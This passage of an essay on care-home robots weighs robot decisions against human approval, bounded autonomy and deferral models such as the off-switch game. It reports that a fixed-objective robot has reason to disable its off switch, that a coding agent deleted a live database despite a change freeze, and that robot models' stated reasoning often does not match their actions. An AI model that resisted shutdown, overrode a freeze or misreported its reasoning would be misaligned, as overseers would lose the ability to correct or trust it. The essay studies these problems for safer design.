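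These reasons apply less to the bath. The robot can fill the tub and wait safely while a carer checks the water with a thermometer. Whether her check helps depends on the errors she catches and the errors she introduces. Suppose that in 1,000 baths a carer working alone would get the temperature wrong 30 times and the robot 10 times. If a carer checking the robot corrects five of its errors and spoils two good baths, seven baths go wrong instead of 10, so her approval is worth having even though she is the worse judge. If she corrects one error and spoils eight good baths, 17 go wrong, and the residents would be better off without her approval.

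The robot's better record therefore doesn't show whether the home should require approval. The home would need to compare the robot's results alone with those of the robot and carer together, and consider what else the carer could have done with her time.

### What counts as a better decision

The home has so far judged baths by whether they scald residents, but residents care about other things too. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, imagines a windowless nursing home staffed only by robots. The beds turn and lift the residents, a machine like "a cross between an octopus and a car wash" bathes them, and no visitor has entered for five years. The residents chat with robot companions and seem happy. Sparrow grants that they may be happier than they would be with stressed and sometimes curt human staff, yet he considers the place a dystopia.

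Sparrow argues that a good life takes more than happiness. A care home could keep its residents in constant ecstasy on morphine, and nobody would call that good care. Satisfying people's wishes isn't enough either, because people in miserable circumstances learn to wish for less. Sparrow thinks some things are good for people whether or not they notice them, and that two of these, recognition and respect, are essential. People have recognition when others acknowledge them as particular individuals and valued members of a community, and respect when others give their aims equal weight. He argues that robots can provide neither, because they have no inner life and do not share human vulnerability.

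Supporters of robot decisions can accept much of this. If recognition is part of a resident's welfare, they can count its loss as a bad outcome, along with the scalds. But that makes it much harder to show that the robot does better. Staff can count scalds, whereas nobody has an obvious way to weigh them against the loss of a bath-time conversation that was the longest of a resident's day. The difficulty is smaller when the robot chooses a route along the corridor. In some intimate tasks, the broader count may favour the robot, since Sparrow concedes that people who are embarrassed to have someone else bathe or dress them might prefer a machine.

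Whoever chooses the measure therefore has great influence over the result. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports on an open letter in which Slotkin, the cardiologist Eric Topol and 18 other clinicians urged governments to clear the way for driverless cars. They relied on a study that found Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on the same streets. Waymo employees wrote the study. That doesn't make the figure wrong, and the study was peer reviewed, but a company can choose which crashes to count and which drivers to compare itself with. The clinicians themselves want the federal government to require standardised data from every developer.

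Residents have even less say over such choices than road users do. Sparrow points out that officials, wealthy companies and engineers at elite universities design care robots for older people who are often isolated, so the designers' idea of a good day may easily displace the residents' own. A home could reduce this risk by asking residents, families and nurses before the trial starts what counts as a good bath, and by having someone other than the manufacturer score the results.

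### When the gains and harms fall on different people

A lower total can also come with a higher risk for a few people. Suppose the home has 40 residents, and carers scald four of them a year, with everyone equally at risk. The robot scalds only one a year, but always one of the same four residents, who have little feeling in their skin and don't cry out when the water is too hot. The total has fallen by three quarters, but the yearly risk for each of those four residents has risen from 10% to 25%.

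Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, would object to this arrangement. They argue that healthcare robots must follow the principle that forbids doctors from harming one person even to protect many others. Under their Partnership Principle, people may not hand a task to an autonomous robot unless they know or reasonably believe that it won't break the obligations they would have if they did the task themselves. A nurse who sent the robot to a resident with numb skin could not defend that decision by citing the home's annual figures.

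This objection has less force when the robot is safer for each resident. Hutler and colleagues take the duty to do no harm to mean, roughly, choosing the safest option for the patient. For the other 36 residents, the robot is the safest option. The German commission likewise prohibited offsetting victims against one another but thought that programming cars to reduce injuries in general might be justifiable.

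Sparrow and Howard face the same problem with driverless cars. Young and reckless drivers cause most fatal crashes, so a driverless car could be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most drivers. Anyone who thinks it wrong to trade one person's safety for another's might want to wait until the cars are safer than nearly every driver. Sparrow and Howard reply that cars safer than the average driver will soon be safer than the best, and that in public health governments should in any case try to reduce total harm, because waiting would risk many lives to spare a few.

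A care home seldom has to make that trade. It can let the robot set the bath temperature for the 36 residents it never scalds and have carers set it for the other four. Expected scalds then fall to 0.4 a year, fewer than with either carers or the robot alone, and nobody is worse off than before. Applied carefully, the argument from outcomes therefore favours letting the robot run some residents' baths and not others'. But the home has to know which residents the robot puts at risk, and it can't learn that from a single average.

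### People who would otherwise go without

Often there is no carer to compare the robot with. If a resident wakes up thirsty at three in the morning while the only carer on duty is helping someone who has fallen, either the robot brings her water or nobody does. According to an essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, some people want robots to care for the elderly because ageing societies have fewer young people to do it and because robots might be cheaper.

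By this argument, the robot meets a lower standard if it is merely better than nothing. The argument is also a strong one against requiring human approval, because the person who would give it is missing. The same reasoning applies to surgery. Hutler and colleagues think autonomous surgical robots may be able to do complex tasks less invasively and more efficiently than surgeons working alone. If a patient has no surgeon within reach and none can supervise from a distance, a rule that a surgeon must approve every cut means she gets no operation. The need is milder in transport, where Sparrow and Howard cite an estimate that driverless cars could increase the miles people travel by up to 14% just by serving the elderly, disabled people and others without a licence.

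The robot must still do better than no help at all. The resident who cannot swallow is safer going thirsty until morning than being given a glass of water. A patient whose operation goes wrong may be worse off than one who waited, particularly if there is no surgeon to repair the damage. The argument is strongest where waiting is dangerous and the robot's likely mistakes are minor. Hutler and colleagues would add that causing harm is generally worse than allowing it, which favours leaving the robot switched off when in doubt. But a care home has taken on a duty to give its residents water, so it can't excuse their thirst as something it merely allowed.

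Sparrow's main reply is that the shortage is partly a choice. Societies could pay carers more or find ways to involve older people in the life of the community. If societies invest in robots instead, older people will have to choose between a robot and no help, so their choosing the robot will prove little. He also calls it naive to expect robots to free carers for conversation, because care providers are under pressure to cut costs and will cut staff. Robots can relieve a shortage of workers only if they do work that people would otherwise have done. He quotes a writer of an Australian industry paper who hoped that technology would reduce the number of people needed for clinical care by perhaps 5%.

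This is a good reason for a government not to treat robots as a substitute for paying carers. But the manager on duty tonight cannot raise wages during her shift, and she should probably let the robot take water to residents who can safely drink. She would have more reason to worry if the owners then used the robot's success to justify removing the night carer.

### Machines with reasons of their own

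These arguments all concern what robots do for people, but Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that people could owe respect to a machine's own autonomy. His idea of autonomy requires more than operating without direction. He counts behaviour as an action only if people can explain it both by its physical causes and by reasons the agent could give for it. Holding one's breath to stop hiccups is an action because the person can give a reason for it, whereas a hiccup or a mosquito's bite has only a physical explanation.

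Hooker imagines a housework robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it answers that its joints are rusting and that its mechanic advised it to avoid water. Hooker thinks that if the owner can routinely have such exchanges, she can reasonably treat the robot as an agent, even if she could predict all its behaviour from its program.

He then argues that an agent's reasons must hold for anyone in the same position. People who lie whenever it is convenient are committed to everyone doing the same, but then nobody would believe the lies and telling them would be pointless. Hooker concludes that such incoherent reasons cannot explain behaviour, so unethical behaviour doesn't count as action and a truly autonomous machine is always ethical. This gives little assurance to a care home choosing a robot, because if the robot behaves badly, that shows only that it wasn't autonomous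 in Hooker's sense.

People's obligations to such a machine would depend on its action plans. An action plan is a decision together with the conditions under which its reasons apply, such as "cross the street if the bus stop is on the other side and no car is coming". Hooker thinks it is wrong to adopt a plan if one must rationally believe that it is inconsistent with another agent's ethical plan. The owner therefore may not throw out her housework robot just because she wants a newer one. But pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car he hasn't seen does not violate his autonomy, because he planned to cross only if no car was coming.

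The care-home robot's plan might be to bring water if pills are due and the resident may drink. A nurse who stopped it because of an order against drinking would be acting consistently with that plan, so even a fully autonomous robot would have no reason to object to a well-informed correction. It might object to a rule that delayed everything it did, although Hooker expects an ethical robot to consent to repairs, and it might accept some checks for similar reasons. He argues that such machines would be the best kind to have, but not that anyone should build them.

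Today's robots may not meet his condition, even when they give reasons in fluent English. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves a robot's performance from reasoning that reflects how the robot chooses. They compared a driving model before and after a round of reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The planned path often improved even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

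*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot arm's movements matched the reasoning its model wrote. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way in the next short burst of motion 9.0% of the time and the opposite way 14.9% of the time. In the other 76.1% of cases it hardly moved, which may sometimes have been harmless, for instance if the arm was still approaching the object. Replacing the reasoning with gibberish caused no detectable drop in task completion. The arm completed 90 of 100 simulated tasks with gibberish and 86 with the original reasoning.

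A driving model in the same study came closer to meeting Hooker's condition. When a second model corrected its reasoning, it wrote about braking more than twice as often and slowed down more afterwards. In 300 difficult simulated drives, its collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The model therefore acts on at least some of its stated reasons, though Hooker would also want those reasons to be coherent and ethical. The robot arm fails the more basic requirement of acting on its stated reasons. When it wrote that it would let go, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened, so a carer who read that it was about to release a glass could not rely on that to predict what it would do next.

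## The case for bounded autonomy

Defenders of bounded autonomy think people should decide what a robot is for and which constraints it works under, and the robot should then decide how to do the job. A care home can accept that a robot sets bath temperatures better than its carers do without letting it decide who has a bath. The manager and nurses might decide that a robot brings water to residents who can safely drink, never wakes anyone and never drives faster than a slow walk. The robot would choose its route, its grip and where on the table to put the glass.

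### Deciding what and deciding how

In an interview for *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene gave the example of a walking robot. The people who control it let the robot decide where to place each foot, as long as its steps don't conflict with a higher command. Greene thinks people should consciously decide which decisions a machine makes.

Schraagen applies a similar idea to the military, assigning mission autonomy to people and platform autonomy to the machine. A commander orders a task, software may help plan it, and the commander adjusts or approves the plan before the drone carries it out alone. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, which covers robots in power grids and other infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) call the person's role "human-in-command", meaning that people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds at which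 the machine must call for help. They expect one system to combine this role with others, so that a person approves some actions and only watches the rest.

Eggert, who contributed to the same book as Schraagen, objects that a machine may still need human control after it starts, even if people controlled how it was set up. People may program a weapon to target enemy fighters, but the weapon later picks the individual, and it may not be clear why it picked that one. Schraagen replies that commanders should refuse such a weapon. If its choices violate the constraints people set, testing should have revealed this before anyone used it.

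His reply covers only what people can know in advance. If a nurse decides at noon that a resident must not drink, a thoroughly tested robot using a list from eight that morning will still bring the resident water at two. The robot follows its constraints perfectly, but they are six hours old. Somebody has to keep the constraints up to date, however well the robot has been tested.

The line between "what" and "how" can also blur. If the home gives the robot the goal of getting residents to drink more, "how" might include waking them, nagging them or withholding the television remote until they drink. Greene asks of flexible machines, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" An employer who tells someone to solve a problem needn't add that they mustn't murder anybody, because the employee already knows. *The second half of harness design* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026)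 proposes software "Bots" that would blur the line further by forming, adjusting and dropping concrete goals of their own, while people set the direction and the resources. As people give machines more general purposes, they have to rely more on the constraints.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) suggests that those constraints should specify the situations in which a machine ought to operate. It adds this moral operational design domain to the operational design domain that engineers of automated vehicles already specify, which covers the roads, weather and traffic in which a vehicle can drive itself. A hammer can be used as a weapon, for example, but people ought to use it on nails. The care-home robot may be able to enter a bedroom while a resident is undressing, and a boundary based only on its abilities would allow that.

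### Why set limits instead of approving actions

Bounded autonomy saves people's limited attention for the decisions that standing rules don't settle. Management researchers call the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise the span of control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that it is crucial to know how many AI agents an expert can similarly oversee without getting too tired or making too many errors. A nurse who spends a minute approving each of 60 requests uses an hour of her day. If standing rules settle 56 of them, she can spend 15 minutes of that hour on each of the other four, which is long enough to check how well a resident swallows.

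*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), which concerns software agents, points out that institutions already delegate authority this way, by ratifying rules instead of every action. Ghanem hypothesizes that when a machine takes very many actions, people who check a sample afterwards will catch more errors than people who approve each one. He describes the kind of experiment that could refute this.

Many errors also do little harm if someone can reverse them. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". He describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite its user's freeze on changes, but the database could be restored from a stored snapshot. In response, the vendor separated test data from live data, improved recovery and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

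Ghanem warns that physical systems would need separate treatment because their effects are often impossible to undo. A robot that scalds someone, for example, cannot reverse the injury. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, describes an "action-consequence gap", in which an identical command can have different physical results depending on the surroundings. This means the same movement may be reversible in one room and not in another. Timing matters too, since a carer can take back a glass of water that a robot left in the wrong room, but only until somebody drinks from it. The argument from reversibility therefore supports fewer robot decisions than software decisions, and it depends on someone noticing the error in time.

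People can also loosen a robot's limits as evidence comes in. A home that at first confines the robot to the corridor might let it into bedrooms after three good months. For Schraagen's harder military cases, where targets move and appear without warning, the engineer Mary Cummings would replace human control with certification, which requires rigorous tests showing that the weapon does better than people would in similar circumstances. By the same standard, the robot could take over a chore once tests showed that it did the chore better than the carers.

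But riskier tasks need stronger evidence. If the robot delivers 300 glasses without a mistake, the home can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%. That would be plenty for stacking towels but far too little for a task where an error could choke someone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes levels of trustworthiness from T0 to T5, each tied to a particular robot, task and setting, and adds that evidence about one configuration may not hold after a material change. So it should also be possible to tighten the limits. If retraining changes how the robot handles glasses, it might go back to delivering water under supervision until it passes the tests again.

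### Where each action belongs

To decide whether an action falls inside the boundary, a home needs to know how much harm the action could do, whether anyone could undo that harm, whether there is time to ask, how unsure the robot is, who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it. Tomašev and colleagues and Ghanem both list severity and reversibility. Ghanem adds time, and Tomašev and colleagues add uncertainty. Who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it matter more for a robot than for most software, because a robot's mistakes can hurt people who never chose to deal with it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues raise the same concern about pedestrians and automated vehicles.

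*Toward a Science of Intent* combines severity and uncertainty in a single rule. An action a must satisfy four conditions, which concern roughly whether it fits what people meant, whether the evidence supports it, whether it follows the proper procedure and whether someone with authority has allowed it. Where a machine can only estimate whether these conditions hold, it may act alone if

$$P(\text{all four conditions hold for } a) \ge \alpha(R(a))$$

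Here R(a) is the severity of the action, and α is the confidence required, which never falls as severity rises. Suppose the home requires 90% for putting away towels and 99.9% for handing over water. A robot that is 99% sure of each of the four conditions, with independent errors, is only about 96% sure that all four hold. It may put away the towels, but it has to ask before handing over the water. The rule's reliability depends on how accurately the robot estimates its own confidence.

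The table applies all six considerations to the care home.

| Action | Possible harm, and whether anyone can undo it | Time to ask | What the robot may get wrong | Who bears the risk, and whether they agreed | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restocking a cupboard | Towels on the wrong shelf; anyone can move them | Plenty | The right shelf | Staff, at the cost of a minute's searching | Inside |
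| Carrying lunch along the corridor | A collision that breaks a hip; not reversible | None once someone steps out | Where people will walk next | Residents and visitors, many of whom never agreed | Inside, at a slow walking pace |
| Leaving water beside a resident | Choking; a carer can remove the glass until she drinks | Several minutes | Whether she is the right person and her notes are current | One resident, who can usually accept or refuse | Inside for residents a nurse has cleared; otherwise it asks |
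| Running a bath | A scald; not reversible | Plenty, while the tub is empty | How hot the water feels to her | One resident, who can ask for a carer instead | It fills the tub alone; a carer tests the water until the robot's record justifies dropping the test |
| Blocking a resident who wants to go out at night | Lost liberty if it acts, a road accident if it doesn't | Perhaps a minute | Her intentions, and her right to leave | One resident, who objects | Outside; it speaks to her and calls a carer |
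| Restraining a resident who is falling | A broken hip if it does nothing, an injury if it grips badly | Less than a second | Whether she is falling or sitting down | One resident, who may have agreed in her care plan | Inside only if she agreed and tests show that the grip does less harm than the fall |

Some dangerous actions may belong inside the table's boundary. Catching a falling resident is among the most dangerous things the robot could do, but nobody can approve it in time. Shneiderman (2020) generally argues for strong human control in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, but makes an exception for airbags and pacemakers for the same reason, provided they are designed extremely carefully, tested extensively and monitored continually. If the home authorises the catch in advance, it would have to approve the whole movement, including how the robot lowers the resident to the floor.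 *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that stopping can be dangerous when a robot is bearing a load, and it would be dangerous for this robot to freeze while holding a frightened woman at an angle.

Blocking the door is different because the resident wants to go through it. Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, find it hard to object to a robot that stops someone from walking into heavy traffic. But they worry about letting the robot classify what is dangerous, because it might go on to take a bottle of alcohol from an older woman in case she got drunk and fell. They also note that a carer shouldn't leap on an ordinary resident who opens a drawer of kitchen knives, but may have a duty to restrain someone with severe suicidal tendencies who does the same. A nurse and a family can go through the existing legal procedures for restricting a person's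 liberty, but a robot can't. Sharkey and Sharkey argue that using a robot to keep people indoors without those procedures could amount to imprisonment without trial.

Agreement also affects how tight a limit should be. The slow pace in the corridor reduces the risk to visitors, who had no say.

### Limits that creep and steps that add up

People who want to keep control of each decision doubt that any boundary will stay where the home first sets it. Sharkey and Sharkey describe how a boundary could move. Somebody still has to watch the pictures from a robot that only carries a camera, so commercial pressure will favour robots that supervise people on their own and let carers stay away for longer.

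Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have widened its limits in much this way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study by Anthropic, which found that new users let the agent work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions and give it more freedom as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. These users may have moved sensibly from approving each step to supervising. But they mostly risk their own work, whereas a carer who comes to trust the robot risks harm to a resident.

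Prescott (2013) replies in *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes?* that critics of care robots often predict the worst outcome without properly analysing how likely it is. He thinks the risk that robots will isolate older people is indirect and may be overstated. He is right that a slippery-slope argument needs evidence, and a home can also make the slide less likely. Ghanem treats each widening of a robot's autonomy as a decision that an organisation records under the name of the person who made it. Such records would stop a boundary from moving unnoticed, but it could still move a long way in small, documented steps. The home could therefore give each permission an expiry date and, at renewal, compare the robot's current role with its role on the first day, not its role last month.

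Actions that are each allowed can also do harm in combination. Suppose the robot moves a resident's walking frame aside to get its trolley through, puts her water on the far table because the near one is full, and dims the lights at ten. She wakes up thirsty, can't find the frame in the dark, and falls. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes a related problem among a robot's parts, which may each pass their tests but fail together because they rest on incompatible assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues worry that harm will spread down chains of AI agents if each agent carries out any request that looks safe by itself. They want agents to challenge an ambiguous request or ask a person. In the resident's case, a limit on results would work better than a limit on single actions. The robot would have to leave the frame and the water within her reach, whatever else it did.

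The same thing can happen to a resident's whole day. Suppose carers spend an hour a day with her, 30 minutes at meals, 10 with her pills and 20 at bath time. If the robot takes over the meals, she has 30 minutes left. If it then takes over the pills she has 20, and if it takes over the baths as well she has none. Each change might be reasonable, and she might even prefer the robot for the bath. Sparrow's windowless nursing home could come about this way, since it contains machines that a family might welcome one at a time, such as a telepresence robot that lets relatives "visit" from home. Limits on separate chores can't prevent this. The home would have to set a minimum for time with carers, say 40 minutes a day, and find other time for it whenever the robot took over a chore.

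Critics also ask who sets the limits on the robot's autonomy. The manufacturer profits when the robot is allowed to do more, and the home's owners save on wages. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger, because Boeing in effect set the boundary between the pilots and an automatic flight-control system without telling the pilots. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed the system couldn't fail, although it relied on a single sensor. The user manual didn't mention the system, and the pilots weren't trained to override it.

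Schraagen answers that many people share in setting the mission, which keeps any one malevolent person from controlling it. This helps only if some of those people have different interests from the manufacturer. A committee of the manufacturer's engineers, its sales staff and the home's finance director would share one point of view, however many members it had. Residents, relatives and nurses should be able to refuse a permission, and the manufacturer should have to show the tests that support each permission it requests.

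### The cost of asking

People who would let robots make any decision they make better than humans have the opposite complaint. They object that each question to a carer takes time, and that her answer may make things worse if the robot is the better judge. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in tasks with grave consequences, where close monitoring can cost so much that giving the job to a person is cheaper. For example, if a carer has to watch the robot the whole time it runs a bath, she could run the bath herself.

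Defenders can accept this. A boundary doesn't require the robot to keep asking about something it has shown it does better, and the water test in the table should end once results with and without it show that it doesn't help. The boundary would still exclude choices where no such record exists, or where people disagree about what a good result is, as with the resident at the door.

A more serious complaint is that those choices are also the hardest, and people would be less prepared to make them. If the robot handles every ordinary bath and calls a carer only when something is odd, the carer loses the practice that ordinary baths used to give her. Schraagen himself cites research on this "automation conundrum", in which better automation leaves people less able to take over when they have to. Sharma and Pursiainen add that stress and too much information make human judgement worse in a crisis,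 which is when their scheme relies on it most.

The home can influence when robots ask for human help. Robots should ask before they start a task whenever they can, and they should ask the person who knows the answer, who may not be the nearest carer. If a robot asks at one o'clock whether a resident may drink, the nurse has time to check the notes, but a call to take over the controls as the glass tips leaves almost no time to respond.

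Ghanem's remedy for lost skill is regular practice without the machine, but this can lead to more mistakes. In the earlier example, carers got the temperature wrong in 30 baths out of 1,000 and the robot in 10. If carers ran one bath in ten to stay in practice, the expected number of wrong baths would rise from 10 to 12. Two more wrong baths may be worth accepting if the robot sometimes breaks down, but residents who take part should know about it. Practice on empty tubs would avoid the risk but would teach carers less about residents.

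### High control together with high automation

Shneiderman treats human control and automation as separate dimensions and argues that good design can achieve a high level of both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure by itself, while its user frames the picture, can tap a different point to focus on, and decides when to shoot. Shneiderman thinks much of this dispute comes from mistakenly assuming, as the familiar ten-level scale of automation suggests, that a machine can do more only if people control less.

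Shneiderman's most useful example for a care home is a pump that gives patients pain relief. A simple drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little human control. A more automated pump could choose doses using body sensors, but these can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for more, with a lockout of typically 6 to 10 minutes between doses and a cap on the total over one to four hours. In the version Shneiderman prefers, the patient squeezes the trigger, software calculates a suitable dose and prevents an overdose, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps.

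Jamieson and Skraaning give Shneiderman some support in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, which questions how well the one-dimensional levels predict anything. Their doubts are a reason to distrust the old scale, but they don't show that a second dimension predicts more. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which restates Shneiderman's framework, stresses that too much automation and too much human control bring different risks, and that the right mixture depends on the setting.

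More automation can give a person more control. A resident whose hands are too weak to turn a tap could tell the robot to make her bath a little warmer, and keep adjusting it, whereas a hurried carer might have run it once and moved on. But if she asks for water hotter than the home's maximum temperature, the robot won't provide it. She and the robot can't both make the final decision about the temperature. The pump likewise gives no dose when a patient squeezes the trigger during the lockout.

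Shneiderman's two dimensions therefore remove the trade-off for a task as a whole, because people and machines can divide its many decisions between them. They do not remove it for a single decision on which the person and the machine disagree. In that case, whoever designed the limit has already chosen which of them prevails. This is often an improvement, because designers have months to consult people and run tests, whereas a carer may have seconds. But designers choose for residents in general, so a nurse should be able to lower the maximum temperature for a resident with numb skin, and perhaps raise it slightly for one who has always liked hot baths and understands the risk.

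Some decisions also happen too fast for the two kinds of control to coexist. Liu and Xu, who adopt Shneiderman's framework, give the example of trading software that could destabilise a market before any trader could react, which would make the trader's authority meaningless. A stop button would be just as meaningless on a robot that is already catching someone.

Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still lack objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, a manufacturer can add a few buttons to a robot and advertise a high level of human control. A home would learn more by asking which decisions the robot makes, who can change each one, and how many seconds that person would have to do so.

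## When should a robot that has learned from data defer to a person?

A rule that a robot must ask when it is unsure does not specify how unsure it has to be. Suppose the robot brings a glass of water to a resident's room while she is out and finds her table covered with old newspapers. It could throw them away, leave them, or ask a carer. Throwing them away gives her a clear table if they are rubbish, but if she was keeping them for an article about her grandson, she loses something nobody can replace.

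The robot defers when it hands this decision to a person instead of acting on its own estimate. The carer may be wrong about the newspapers too, so deferring isn't always the careful choice. Whether it is depends on how likely the robot and the carer each are to be wrong, and on how bad their mistakes would be.

### The off-switch game

Researchers usually study deferral with small mathematical games. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced the best known one in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) because they were worried about machines with a fixed objective. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch because, as co-author Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". They wanted to know what would give a robot a reason to leave the switch alone.

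In the off-switch game, the robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which is worth some amount U to the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0. The robot aims to get the person as much value as possible, but only the person knows U. The robot has only a probability for each value U might take. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) stresses that the game fits any situation in which a machine can pass a decision to a person, so "switching off" can mean turning down a proposal.

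Suppose the person never errs and approves the action only when it does no harm. Compared with the better of acting and switching off, the robot then gains this much by waiting:

$$\text{gain} = \min\{\,P(U>0)\,E[U \mid U>0],\;\; P(U<0)\,E[-U \mid U<0]\,\}$$

The left-hand term is the value of the good actions the person allows, which the robot would lose by switching itself off. The right-hand term is the harm the person prevents, which the robot would cause by acting at once. Neither term can be negative, so waiting never does worse than switching off or acting at once. Waiting does strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad result, even if the probability of a bad result is very small.

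The result depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by asking a perfect judge and loses by asking an imperfect one. Deferring also helps only if the person's answer depends on whether the action is good, since the robot learns nothing from a switch that someone presses at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch, because the car's task is clear and a toddler can't judge its driving.

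### What a question is worth

Suppose throwing the newspapers away is worth +10 if they are rubbish and −20 if the resident was keeping them. From its records of past tidying, the robot estimates a 0.7 probability that they are rubbish. Throwing them away is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, slightly better than leaving them.

If the robot asks, the carer gives the wrong answer with probability e. She approves throwing out rubbish with probability 1 − e, and she mistakenly approves throwing out papers the resident wanted with probability e. Asking is therefore worth

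$$0.7 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.3 \times 20 \times e = 7 - 13e$$

This is more than 1 when e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. A robot this unsure should ask almost anyone who does better than a coin toss. The table repeats the calculation for a more certain robot.

| Probability that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting | Value of asking | Asking pays if e is below | Gain from asking a carer who errs one time in ten |
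|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 − 13e | 0.46 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 | −0.8 |

Suppose the robot's estimate rises to 0.99 after more months of tidying. If that estimate is right, the robot should stop asking a carer who errs one time in ten. In 1,000 piles of newspapers, she would save 9 of the 10 that residents wanted, gaining 180 points, but she would also keep 99 piles of rubbish, losing 990.

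Suppose the true probability is 0.9, because the robot learned mostly from residents who read a paper once and drop it, while the residents it now serves keep cuttings. The same carer would save 90 of the 100 wanted piles, gaining 1,800 points, and keep 90 piles of rubbish, losing 900. Asking her would therefore gain 0.9 points a pile. But the robot still uses 0.99, so it doesn't ask, and it throws away ten times as many wanted papers as it expects to. The error may also last, because once the robot stops asking, it no longer gets the carer's answers, which could have corrected its estimate. It has to rely on complaints from residents who may not remember what was on the table.

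Too much doubt also makes a robot less useful. If its estimate were stuck at 0.7 when the truth was 0.9, it would ask even a carer who was wrong 30% of the time, and the residents would get 5.7 points a pile instead of the 7 they would get if it acted without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. They conclude that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. The home needs a robot that is right about nine times in ten when it is 90% sure. Engineers can test whether its confidence is accurate and partly correct it if it isn't.

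The robot must also know how bad a mistake would be, and data on people's choices may not show this. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a robot that learns someone's taste in risotto from her comparisons between recipes with more or less butter. Like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, they find that the robot must stay uncertain to have a reason to defer to a person who makes mistakes. They also note that however many comparisons she makes, these show only how she ranks the recipes. A robot could similarly learn that a resident prefers her cuttings to a clear table without learning whether losing them would be 20 points or 200 points worse for her. If the difference is 200, even a robot that is rightly 99% sure should ask the carer who errs one time in ten.

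Asking also takes the carer's time. At a true probability of 0.9, asking adds 0.9 points, so the home should drop the question if the interruption loses more than that. At 0.99, asking even a carer who never made mistakes would add only 0.2 points. Freedman and Gleave (2022) imagine in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* a household robot that asks for permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but it would be too annoying to use. They think a good assistant will sometimes act without asking, and suggest treating a machine's openness to correction as a matter of degree.

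How often real overseers err is an empirical question, but a single error rate is not enough to decide whether a robot should ask them. The general formula of Wängberg and colleagues uses one probability of error for good actions and another for bad ones. If 70% of the piles are rubbish, a carer who taps "yes" to every request is right 70% of the time, but asking her is worth 1 point, the same as not asking, and takes up her time. Asking is worth 3.1 points if the carer is also right 70% of the time but is equally likely to err on rubbish and on piles worth keeping.

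People may also err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person who approves an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means more mistakes. For a robot whose estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

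$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Suppose β is 1 and the robot expects an action to be worth 4. If σ is 4, the limit is 8 and the robot waits. If more data halve σ to 2, the limit drops to 2 and the robot acts. Because the limit is proportional to the square of σ, the reason to ask shrinks faster than the uncertainty.

### Obedience and the autonomy advantage

In the off-switch game, the robot makes one proposal and the person answers once, but a carer gives a robot orders every day, and the robot can learn from them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) studies this case. For example, a carer might tell the robot each afternoon how to set a resident's curtains. Each setting has features, such as how bright and how warm it makes the room, and the carer gives each feature a weight that the robot doesn't know. The robot estimates the weights from her orders, then chooses the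 setting that scores highest on its estimate, even if she has just ordered a different one.

Milli and colleagues assume that the person is noisily rational, meaning she is more likely to give better orders but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that she orders action a is proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where Q(a) is the action's value to her. She almost always orders the best action when β is close to zero, and her orders approach random choice as β grows.

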